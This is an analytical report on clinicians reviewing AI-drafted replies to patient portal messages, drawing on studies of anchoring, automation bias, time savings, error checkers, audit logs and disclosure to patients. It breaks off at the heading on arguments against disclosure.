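A reader can catch a false statement by comparing it with what she knows, but to catch an omission she has to think of the missing point herself. The draft in the calf-pain example does not mention clots, so the doctor has no statement about them to disagree with, and its advice about rest and ice would be reasonable for a strained muscle. If the missing fact is in the chart, even a careful reading of the draft will not reveal it.

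The data do not clearly show that omissions are harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI-written clinical notes, reports that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the objective errors. The Biro study used so few errors that it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Another possibility is that reviewers who skim miss both kinds equally, and that omissions are harder to catch only for reviewers who are paying attention.

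The same paper cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside the text found 50.4% of omissions. Opening the chart may therefore help, although the two studies used different tasks. The paper's best automated checkers caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions, so software is not yet an obvious substitute for the clinician. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) sorts the possible errors in a draft into 59 types and describes a checker for portal messages that compares each draft with similar past messages and their replies.

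### Failing to check and anchoring

A clinician can read a draft attentively, open the chart and still send the wrong advice because of anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgment. Suppose a draft tells a patient to make an appointment for next week. A nurse thinks this is too late and changes it to "within three days", but she would have written "today" without the draft. The hospital's log would show two minutes of work and an edit that looked sensible.

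More time helps clinicians who fail to check drafts, but it may do little for those who check a draft after anchoring on it. A hospital might reduce anchoring by asking clinicians to record how urgent a message is before they see the draft, although this would take some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts as they estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumor cells. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their estimates 67 times from one side of a 25% threshold to the other to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, about 7% of the 560 assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgment, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

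Clinicians reviewing a draft see the AI's answer first, but this order may matter less than the theory of anchoring suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether they used it as a first or second opinion.

### How drafts changed oncologists' replies

The best evidence on anchoring in patient messages comes from *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), which reports a two-stage study run in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 generated 100 cases of patients with cancer, each with a question about symptoms. An oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic, and GPT-4 drafted a reply to each question. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts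 until they were fit to send. Each handled 26 cases at each stage, and 56 of the 100 cases went to two oncologists, so the study produced 156 assessments of drafts.

In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the physician judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. These figures show how often drafts needed correction, but they don't measure how often physicians failed to correct them. Because the figures count assessments, the 11 findings of severe harm may refer to fewer than 11 drafts. According to a press release from Mass General Brigham, the health system that runs the hospital, the physicians judged the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases and ready to send unedited in 58.3%.

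The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Chen and colleagues also compared the content of the three sets in ten categories, such as education and instructions to seek care. The edited replies differed clearly from the physicians' own replies but not measurably from the drafts. This matters for safety because the drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell a patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to state what the clinician would do next. The drafts offered more education, self-care advice and instructions on what to do if symptoms got worse.

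The drafts also made the physicians agree with one another more. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two physicians assess the same 100 patients and each tells 50 of them to come in today. If they chose at random, they would be expected to agree on 50 patients. If they agree on 55, kappa is (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.10, which was the study's average for replies that the physicians wrote themselves. If they agree on 76, kappa is 0.52, the average for edited drafts.

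A low kappa for unaided replies means that the content of a patient's reply depended heavily on which physician answered, so some of the increase in agreement could be an improvement. Some of it is also almost automatic, because two physicians who keep the same paragraph of education from the draft will agree about education without having changed their minds about the patient. But kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so it also goes up when two physicians both keep the advice of a draft that understates the danger, which leaves the patient worse off.

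The study has other limits. Six oncologists at one hospital took part, and GPT-4 generated both the patients' questions and the answers. The researchers did not tell the physicians who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases the physicians thought a person had written a GPT-4 draft, according to Mass General Brigham. A clinician answering real messages usually knows that software wrote the draft and might be more suspicious of it.

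### Whether the judgment is still the clinician's own

Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians who appear only to borrow the model's wording might also be adopting its assessment. The law would probably hold the signer responsible either way. Ethically, a signature usually implies that the signer made a judgment, and a patient who writes to her doctor presumably wants that judgment.

A doctor who thinks over a colleague's suggestion and accepts it has made her own judgment, even though the idea came from someone else. A more useful test of who made a decision is whether the doctor would have decided differently if the draft had been different and the patient the same. If the doctor treating the woman with the swollen calf would have approved either a draft recommending a week's rest or one recommending a visit that day, the model made the decision. If the doctor would have rejected the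 advice to rest, the decision to bring the patient in is the doctor's own, even if the doctor sends the second draft word for word.

By this test, the same clinician could own one signed reply but not another. Chen and colleagues could not apply the test because each invented patient had only one draft. Researchers could apply it by giving similar physicians drafts with opposite advice for the same patient and measuring how closely the final advice followed the draft.

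Advice from people can have the same effect. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues gave readers advice written by people, some of it labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made the readers significantly less accurate whatever the label. This supports comparing an AI draft with a trainee's note, because residents' work has presumably always anchored the attending physicians who review it. But one resident influences a few patients a day, while a language model can repeat the same mistake in drafts for every inbox in a health system.

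### Newer models and other clinical tasks

Researchers have tested newer models mostly on diagnosis, where the right answer is easier to agree on. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. One group received accurate advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

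Physicians offered accurate AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since the other half had no errors, the loss in the cases with errors was probably closer to 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average also includes some physicians who never saw the bad advice. The control group had accurate AI advice rather than none, so the trial measures the harm from errors but not whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

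A later trial by a similar method, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy score and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A similar signal in the inbox could direct a clinician's attention to doubtful drafts, but it could also lead her to skim those marked green, including any with errors that all three models had missed.

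Adding sources to AI advice may help less than regulators hope. The FDA's exclusion for decision support, for example, requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, first without help and then with an AI answer and its citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

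The citations may have helped some physicians and misled others. When the AI was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The researchers did not randomly assign which citations looked convincing, and physicians already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources more generously. Still, clinicians might find it harder to reject a draft that cites a guideline.

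Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. The share fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, and most licensed products are probably wrong less often.

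*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms were wrongly read by a computer as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The error was at least visible in the tracing, which a clinician could have checked on the spot.

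Some evidence is more encouraging. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, retina specialists rated replies to 21 common patient questions and gave the highest quality scores to GPT-4 drafts that an expert had edited. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently correct details such as names, doses and test results in notes from ambient scribes. However, those clinicians had been at the consultation and knew what the note should contain, whereas a nurse answering a portal message may know only what the patient wrote.

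*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real care, found no sign of anchoring. Researchers reading the physicians' notes could do little better than guess whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. But these physicians could also question and examine their patients, so the AI's output was only one of their sources.

No published trial seems to have planted errors in drafted replies from a 2026 model. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (October 2026) compared drafts from Epic with drafts from two systems that a hospital managed itself, using 51 real messages. Clinicians rated the hospital's drafts higher, mainly for completeness and empathy, but still had occasional concerns about clinical recommendations. The study concluded that people still need to review drafts before they reach patients,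 but it did not test how well people do this.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A clinician whose name will appear under a reply might read more carefully than a volunteer in a simulation, so the miss rates above may not hold for clinicians' actual inboxes.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

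The number of harmful replies that reach patients depends on how often clinicians use the drafts, how often those drafts are dangerous and how often clinicians miss the danger. As a hypothetical example, suppose patients send a clinic 1,000 messages and clinicians use the draft for 20% of them, or 200. If 1% of those drafts, or two, are dangerous and clinicians miss the danger 70% of the time, 1.4 harmful replies go out on average.

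If a better model cut the share of dangerous drafts to 0.1%, but clinicians relaxed and missed 90% of them, there would be 0.2 dangerous drafts and 0.18 harmful replies per 1,000 messages. Harmful replies would fall almost eightfold, even though clinicians would catch a smaller share of the dangerous drafts. Review would stop 0.02 harmful replies per 1,000 messages, down from 0.6.

| Invented case, per 1,000 messages | Drafts used | Dangerous drafts | Share missed | Harmful replies sent | Harmful replies stopped |
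|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 200 | 2 | 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Better model | 200 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Better model, used four times as often | 800 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Better model after a faulty update | 200 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The third row assumes that clinicians use drafts more often when the drafts are better, which cancels part of the improvement. In the last row, a faulty update makes 1% of drafts dangerous again, but clinicians still trust the drafts as much as they did before the update. As a result, more harmful replies go out than if the model had always been that weak. This is a reason for hospitals to test every change to a model or prompt themselves rather than rely on clinicians to notice that the drafts have become worse.

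A large enough improvement in the model makes patients safer even if clinicians become less vigilant, because at worst they miss every dangerous draft. With 200 drafts in use, patients are safer than with the weaker model if fewer than 0.7% of drafts are dangerous, even if nobody reads them.

Clinicians also have to review more drafts to stop each harmful reply when the model is better. They review about 333 drafts for each one they stop with the weaker model, and 10,000 with the better one. At 30 seconds a draft, this is just under three hours of reading in the first case and about 83 hours in the second. These figures leave out other benefits of review, which also removes smaller mistakes, adds facts that the model never received, and leaves a clinician aware of what the patient has reported. A hospital might still use the figures to argue for automated replies, on the grounds that these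 hours would do more good elsewhere.

It also leaves out the replies clinicians would have written themselves. If 0.5% of those were harmful, clinicians would have written one harmful reply to the same 200 messages. The weaker model would then have made patients less safe and the better model would have made them much safer. Nobody has good figures for any of these rates in live care, including the rate for replies clinicians write from scratch.

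### A field study that could settle the question

Airports already test whether screeners notice rare dangers. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe a system, required in many countries, that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener it was a test. A health system could test clinicians in a similar way by placing messages from invented patients, with fabricated charts, among the real ones. Clinicians would agree to take part without knowing when the test messages would arrive, and a bad reply to a test message could not reach a real patient.

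For each test message, the researchers would randomly give the clinician a sound draft, a dangerous draft or no draft. Comparing each type of draft with no draft would show how many misses dangerous drafts cause, which Biro's simulation could not do, and how many mistakes sound drafts prevent. In a fourth group, clinicians would record the urgency of the message before seeing a dangerous draft. If they missed fewer dangers than clinicians who saw the dangerous draft first, that would point to anchoring. The researchers could also use audit logs to see who had opened the chart, which would help to separate clinicians who did not look from those who looked and still missed the danger.

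The test messages would have to be rare. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, adding known targets to a search task made people better at finding the real ones, apparently because targets seemed more common. Frequent tests would therefore make clinicians more alert than usual, and the measured miss rate would be too low. One test a month for each of 500 clinicians would produce 3,000 results in six months. A hospital that wanted to keep its staff alert could later send more tests. The benefit in the experiments depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones, so a hospital worried about omissions would have to use test messages with information left out.

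Test messages cannot show how often real drafts are dangerous. To measure that, researchers would randomly switch drafting on or off for real messages and ask independent clinicians to judge the replies against the charts, without knowing which had begun as drafts. If 0.7% of signed replies were harmful, as in the first row of the table, they would need about 6,700 replies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that clinicians working without drafts sent half as many harmful replies. At the better model's rate of 0.09%, they would need about 52,000 in each group. Several large health systems could collect that many messages quickly, but having experts judge them all would be expensive.

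## Whether review gets enough time in daily practice

To catch an error in a draft, a clinician has to read it against the patient's message and sometimes open the chart. This takes time, and saving time was one of the main reasons health systems bought the software. Most studies of drafting tools in live use have found little or no time savings.

### The pilots of 2023 and 2024

The early pilots tested software that vendors have since replaced or improved. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues compared 35 days of drafting in summer 2023 with an earlier period of the same length. The average clinician used the draft in 20% of the replies for which one was available. The time to read and answer a message rose by about 12 seconds, from roughly 260, but the increase could easily have been due to chance. Clinicians' average score for mental workload nevertheless fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point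 scale, and their exhaustion scores fell too. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no control group, so a quieter month might explain some of the improvement.

The Stanford pilot could also have missed a real time saving. If using a draft had saved 30 seconds, a clinician who used drafts for a fifth of their replies would have saved an average of 6 seconds per reply. The results varied so much between clinicians that the margin of error was about 17 seconds either way.

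A UC San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, used a stronger design. Researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and followed 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time did not clearly change. These averages include replies physicians wrote from scratch, so they probably spent some of the extra reading time on drafts they discarded.

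*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) followed 27 physicians in Wisconsin for about eight months. They used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%) and sent 202 with little or no editing, which is 15% of the drafts they used and 2.6% of all drafts. They rewrote nearly half of the drafts they used so heavily that less than two-thirds of the text still matched the original. An improved prompt reduced the share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down from 12.0% to 8.2% but did not increase use. Use rose to 35.8% only after 17 nurses joined and staff received more training.

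Utilization rates depend heavily on what researchers count as use. In the 2024 study in Groningen, physicians clicked to start from the draft in 58% of 919 replies but kept a meaningful part of its text in only 25%. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues timed those replies. Physicians who kept part of the draft typically took 53 seconds before starting to reply and 74 seconds to write, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. The typical total was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, which was not a significant difference. Physicians who started from a draft and then deleted nearly all of it took 171 seconds. Because physicians chose when to use drafts, the messages in each group may have differed in difficulty.

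Other pilots also found low use. Clinicians in Colorado used 12% of 21,323 drafts, according to the systematic review by Hu and colleagues. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts, and replies that began as drafts took 6.76% less time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message but says the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Guo and colleagues concluded that time savings were inconsistent across the live pilots, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

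### Results from 2026

TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that, in a study at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, turnaround was 29.5% faster when clinicians used the drafting tool but 8.6% slower overall after the hospital introduced it. Clinicians did no less messaging work after hours. For messages that arrived outside clinic hours, they did more, perhaps because a ready-made draft tempted them to answer from home. The researchers urged caution about the after-hours findings because the data were not robust.

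The two turnaround figures are compatible. Clinicians probably chose drafts for simple messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, and the researchers think reviewing and correcting drafts contributed to the overall delay. Overton (2026) notes in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* that the study was retrospective, so other changes at the hospital, such as a growing number of messages, could also have slowed replies.

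Turnaround time is also a poor measure of how long staff spend on messages. TechTarget describes it as how soon patients get their answers, which includes any time a message waits unopened, so a clinic could shorten it without saving its staff any time. In the New York study, 20 seconds was about 7% of the total, so its researchers must have been measuring a process of about five minutes, not the hours a patient may wait. The Columbia and New York percentages therefore probably measure different things.

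*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes research by Poursoltan and colleagues on which edits take the most time. Edits to clinical interpretations took longest per message, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because physicians made so many of them. A hospital could save time safely by giving the model accurate appointment data, which would avoid many scheduling edits, but the time a physician spends correcting an interpretation is the part of review that protects the patient.

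### What clinicians would have to change

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far AI drafts differ from what clinicians would write. This Dartmouth study used 146,000 primary care exchanges from a rural health system between 2020 and 2024. Most of them were used to train models, and the comparison used about 700 test messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. According to the paper, the researchers could not use their models on live messages, so no patient received these drafts. The university's news article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the impression that the portal was already using AI to draft replies.

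Three small language models, used without adaptation, included a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, while clinicians included one in 34% of their replies. The models proposed a treatment plan in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies, but asked about symptoms in only 2%, compared with 36% for clinicians. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that a tendency to assess and plan could lead to over-diagnosis, but they did not measure whether any diagnoses were wrong.

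In one example from Dartmouth's article, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician removed this and instead asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only checked for false statements could easily have approved the AI's draft. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found a similar weakness in drafts for a primary care practice. Gathering information was a limitation in 37% of the drafts for general messages and a strength in 30%.

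To estimate the editing a draft would need, the Dartmouth researchers used a language model to match each sentence of a clinician's reply with content in the draft. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combined the two in one score:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

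Suppose a draft has ten sentences. The clinician would keep two of them, and those two cover two of the five sentences in her own reply. Precision is then 0.2, recall is 0.4, and the score is about 0.27. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the study, scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

Human drafts also scored low, at only 0.24, when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences in style and judgment between clinicians, and a hospital cannot remove it just by buying a more accurate model. Training on clinicians' preferences helped with content. The adapted models gave an assessment in 28% of drafts and asked about symptoms in 29%, both fairly close to the clinicians' rates.

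None of these scores measures time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but that a draft needing changes to 75% of its text may take longer to fix than writing a new reply. He guesses that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for a substantial benefit. Hospitals may get closer to that with their own systems. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, clinicians judged that drafts from two hospital-managed systems would need less editing than Epic's, though the study did not test whether this would reduce their workload.

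### The conflict between saving time and reading carefully

A clinician saves time on a message only if reading, checking and editing the draft takes less time than writing a reply. Better drafts need less editing, but they take just as long to read, and a clinician cannot know that a particular draft is sound without checking it.

The UC San Diego physicians typically spent about 70 seconds writing a reply before they had drafts. Reading a 100-word draft takes about 25 seconds, which leaves 45 seconds for everything else. Checking the chart to confirm a statement that the patient's last kidney test was normal could easily take that long. This adds no work for a physician who would have looked up the result anyway, but one who would not have mentioned the test now has an extra statement to verify. If she instead skims each draft for ten seconds and sends it, she saves a minute per message,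 or forty minutes a day if she answers forty messages.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) calls this problem an "accountability paradox". Three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. They changed only about 8% of the content but did not report meaningful time savings, because they remained responsible for the reports and had to verify everything in them. The study was very small and did not involve patient messages, but it suggests that when drafts need little editing, the only way left to save much time is to spend less of it checking them.

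Hospital managers can measure time much more easily than missed errors. Suppose a clinic expects drafts to save each nurse an hour a day and assigns her an extra hour's worth of messages. If the drafts save only ten minutes, she has to make up the other fifty, most easily by reading less carefully. The clinic's records would then appear to confirm the expected saving. Handling times could also fall because the drafts had improved, so a hospital that measures only time cannot tell better software from less careful review.

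Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Back*, interviewed 21 physicians who had used AI drafts at the University of California, Irvine. The physicians overwhelmingly regarded their own review as the main ethical safeguard. One worried that overworked medical assistants "may just point and click". The interviewers did not observe this behavior, and the live pilots did not test whether pressure to save time makes clinicians read less.

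### Low use and heavy editing as evidence of care

The pilots also contain evidence that clinicians do not automatically sign AI drafts. Clinicians in Stanford, Wisconsin, Colorado and New York ignored most of their drafts, and the Wisconsin physicians substantially rewrote many of those they used.

This is good evidence that clinicians in the pilots did not accept drafts by default, but weaker evidence that they checked the replies they signed. A physician who rejects eight of ten drafts for length or tone may still sign the other two without checking the medical advice, and the patient's safety depends on those two. Heavy editing is also weaker evidence of checking. The Dartmouth comparison shows that clinicians would rewrite much of a colleague's reply too, and in the simulation with planted errors, some physicians edited drafts but left the errors in.

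Little or no editing also doesn't prove that a review was careless. A clinician may read a sound draft closely and find nothing to change, and even a small edit can be important. Afshar and colleagues classed a sent reply as nearly identical to the draft if at least 97.5% of its text matched. In a 500-character message, that allows about twelve characters of changes, enough to turn "next week" into "today", a correction that could save a patient's life.

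The pilots probably show clinicians at their most careful. The tool was new, and many participants had volunteered and knew researchers were studying it. Use of the drafts rose when hospitals improved the prompts or trained more staff. If clinicians come to use most drafts, low use will no longer protect patients, and hospitals will depend more on how well clinicians review the drafts.

### Safeguards that hospitals can add

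A hospital can switch off drafting for messages that need no reply or carry the most risk. In the New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, staff never answered 80% of messages, and the drafts for those messages added to the review burden. The hospital could have avoided many of these drafts with little loss. The Columbia researchers thought the tool worked best for simple messages, such as refill requests. Stanford excluded messages that had attachments, were in languages other than English, or were sent on a patient's behalf.

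These limits depend on sorting messages correctly before a clinician reads them. At Stanford, an older and cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted them into general questions, results, medications and paperwork. If a patient asks for a refill and mentions in her last line that her calf is swollen, her message could end up in the medications category. The pilots did not compare the safety of restricted and unrestricted drafting, so the main argument for these limits is that they reduce unnecessary work.

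In Groningen, physicians had to open a draft as a reply before they could send it to the patient. This makes accidental or one-click sending harder, but a physician can still send the draft unread. The study did not compare this design with one that allowed immediate sending. A hospital could go further and require the clinician to open the chart before answering a message about new symptoms. It should also prevent staff from approving several drafts at once, because bulk signing contributed to the injury in *Lowe*. A compulsory waiting time seems less useful, since a clinician can spend it looking at another screen.

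Another model can search the draft for errors before the clinician reads it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* tested such a system, called RAEC, on stored messages at Stanford. RAEC gives the checking model up to five similar past messages with their replies, preferably from the same physician or department.

The researchers compared RAEC with one physician's judgment of 100 drafts. RAEC's list of specific errors matched the physician's exactly for 50% of drafts, compared with 33% for a version without the past replies. RAEC found 59 of the 102 errors the physician identified (58%), but it also reported 75 that the physician had not, so more than half of its warnings were false by the physician's standard. The errors included problems of tone and workflow as well as medical mistakes, so these figures do not measure how many dangerous drafts RAEC would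 catch.

A clinician who had to work through that many false warnings would lose more time and might start to ignore them. As with traffic-light signals, a clinician who trusted RAEC might skim drafts without a warning, even though it missed 42% of the errors. Past replies are also an imperfect guide, because if a clinic's doctors have rarely asked about pregnancy when a patient reports nausea, the model may not flag a draft that omits the question. RAEC might be more useful for choosing which replies a second clinician should examine than for showing the first clinician which drafts are safe.

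A hospital could also routinely plant test messages containing errors, like those in the proposed field study, although the evidence that such tests keep people alert comes from search tasks. The tests would measure how many errors nurses catch, which time data can't show. If nurses handled messages 20% faster after an update but caught half as many test errors, the hospital would know that the faster review was putting patients at risk. Staff would be more likely to accept the tests if managers used the results to adjust workloads instead of disciplining individuals.

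**Sampling sent replies.** An independent clinician can compare a random sample of signed replies with the patients' messages and charts. This measures the quality of the final advice, whereas the other methods mostly assess the draft or the reviewer. But it requires large samples when errors are rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and the hospital would need about 300 for a 95% chance. If 0.1% are harmful, it would need about 3,000 for the same 95% chance.

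A hospital could improve its chances of finding bad advice by oversampling replies about symptoms, replies signed within seconds, and replies to patients who visited an emergency department in the following week. The Stanford researchers object that retrospective review is hard to scale and cannot prevent harm as it happens. The first patient may receive the bad advice before anyone checks it, but a reviewer who reads the sample the same day might still be able to call her.

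Even with these safeguards, clinicians need time for review. A hospital can give them that time by counting portal work when it sets their schedules, and by checking whether drafts save time before it increases the number of messages.

### Audit logs as evidence in a lawsuit

Researchers timed these replies using audit logs. In the Stanford study, reading time ran from when a clinician last viewed a message to when they started a reply, and writing time ran from then until they sent it. The text of the drafts may also be kept in the records. For the RAEC study, researchers extracted more than 146,000 patient messages, each with its draft and final reply, from three months of Stanford's records.

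In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, so an injured patient's lawyer could request the log and the draft. A technical witness might have to explain what each entry means, because the times are harder to interpret than they look.

Recorded times can understate or overstate how long a clinician spent considering a reply. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's message at nine, opens her chart, and thinks about the reply for several minutes before being called away to an emergency. If he reopens the message at noon and sends the draft six seconds later, the Stanford definition counts only those six seconds. Conversely, a clinician who takes a phone call with a draft on the screen may appear to have studied it for ten minutes. The Groningen researchers excluded the longest times for this reason, and also tried to identify physicians who had clicked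 on the draft by mistake and then deleted it. A lawyer would therefore need the full history of the message, including earlier viewings and any work by other staff, and not just the last interval.

| Record | What it could help to prove | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Time from last opening to sending | The signer did not read the whole draft in that session | Whether they had read it earlier |
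| Chart access | The signer never opened the note that recorded an earlier clot | Whether a competent clinician would have opened it |
| Draft and sent text | Which words the signer changed | Whether they thought about the words they left |
| Times for hundreds of replies | The signer, or the whole clinic, routinely signed within seconds | Whether haste caused the error in this reply |

An expert witness might compare the signer's times with published ones. At UC San Diego, physicians with access to drafts typically started a reply about 31 seconds after opening the message, but in a quarter of replies they started within about 15 seconds. Colleagues without drafts started within 9 seconds in a quarter of theirs. Short reading times are therefore common even without AI, especially for simple messages such as a thank-you with a scheduling question. The figures also exclude writing time, during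 which a physician may still be reading the draft.

The six seconds in the calf-pain example are more revealing if they cover all the doctor's work, from first opening the message to sending the reply. Six seconds is too short to read a typical draft, let alone the patient's message. If the doctor testified that they had carefully considered a clot and ruled it out, the log would badly damage their credibility.

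A log showing six seconds of review would not by itself prove negligence, because the claim depends on the advice and the harm it caused. The log would matter most in a borderline case, where experts disagree about whether a competent doctor could have given the same advice after proper thought. It might also support a claim for punitive damages, particularly if the doctor had signed hundreds of replies as quickly. Many states allow these damages for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

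Logs can also help the defense. A nurse might use them to show that she opened the patient's chart, looked at the medication list and changed "within a week" to "within two days" before sending the reply. That would be evidence of real review, though two days could still have been too long. If the logs showed that every nurse in the clinic had forty seconds per message, they would support her claim that the hospital had made careful review impossible.

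## Whether patients should be told that AI drafted a signed reply

Audit logs record how a clinician handled a draft, but the patient sees only the signed message. The hospital's policy usually determines whether the patient learns that AI drafted it, since even California's disclosure law exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

The right policy may depend on what the message is about. Suppose AI drafts two replies, and a physician signs both with few changes. One tells a patient who asked for more of her blood pressure tablets that the pharmacy will have them tomorrow. The other goes to a patient who read in his portal that a scan found a small nodule in his lung, and who asked whether it is cancer. It explains that most such nodules are harmless and recommends another scan in six months.

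### Arguments for telling patients

A patient who gets a signed reply from her doctor will probably assume the doctor wrote it, and the text seldom gives her reason to doubt this. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 392 laypeople correctly identified replies as human or AI about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another, patient advisers could not tell the difference for 76% of messages. Tom Detner, a 70-year-old patient in Denver, said that an AI-generated message from his doctor "sounded exactly like him", according to Medical Xpress (2024). He knew AI had been used only because the message ended with a disclosure, which he was glad to see.

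Disclosing that AI drafted a message corrects a patient's false belief about who wrote it, but not a false belief about how carefully the doctor reviewed it. Who wrote the message hardly matters for the refill, because the patient just wants her tablets. The man with the nodule, though, is likely to take the reassurance as a sign that his doctor looked at the scan report and was not worried. If the doctor did, the man is right about what matters most to him, whoever chose the words. But if the doctor signed after only a glance, the reassurance misleads him, and so would a label saying that the doctor had reviewed the draft.

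Mello also argues for disclosure on the grounds that patients could take the AI's role into account when they weigh a recommendation. The refill patient is better placed to check the reply, because she can compare the dose in it with the one on her bottle. The man with the nodule can't judge whether six months is the right interval, but he could still notice that the reply ignored his forty years of smoking, or ask whether the doctor had seen the scan report.

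Supporters of disclosure also worry about what happens when patients find out later. UC San Diego's leaders feared that AI-assisted replies would differ from a clinician's usual style and make patients doubt that the replies were authentic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* Studies of laypeople suggest that few patients would notice from the style alone, but some could learn from a news story or a lawsuit. A patient who learned that AI had drafted her refill notice would probably not mind. A man who learned that AI had drafted the message about his nodule might feel, if it turned out to be cancer, that his doctor had left him to a machine. There is little evidence on how patients react to such a discovery.

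### Arguments against telling them

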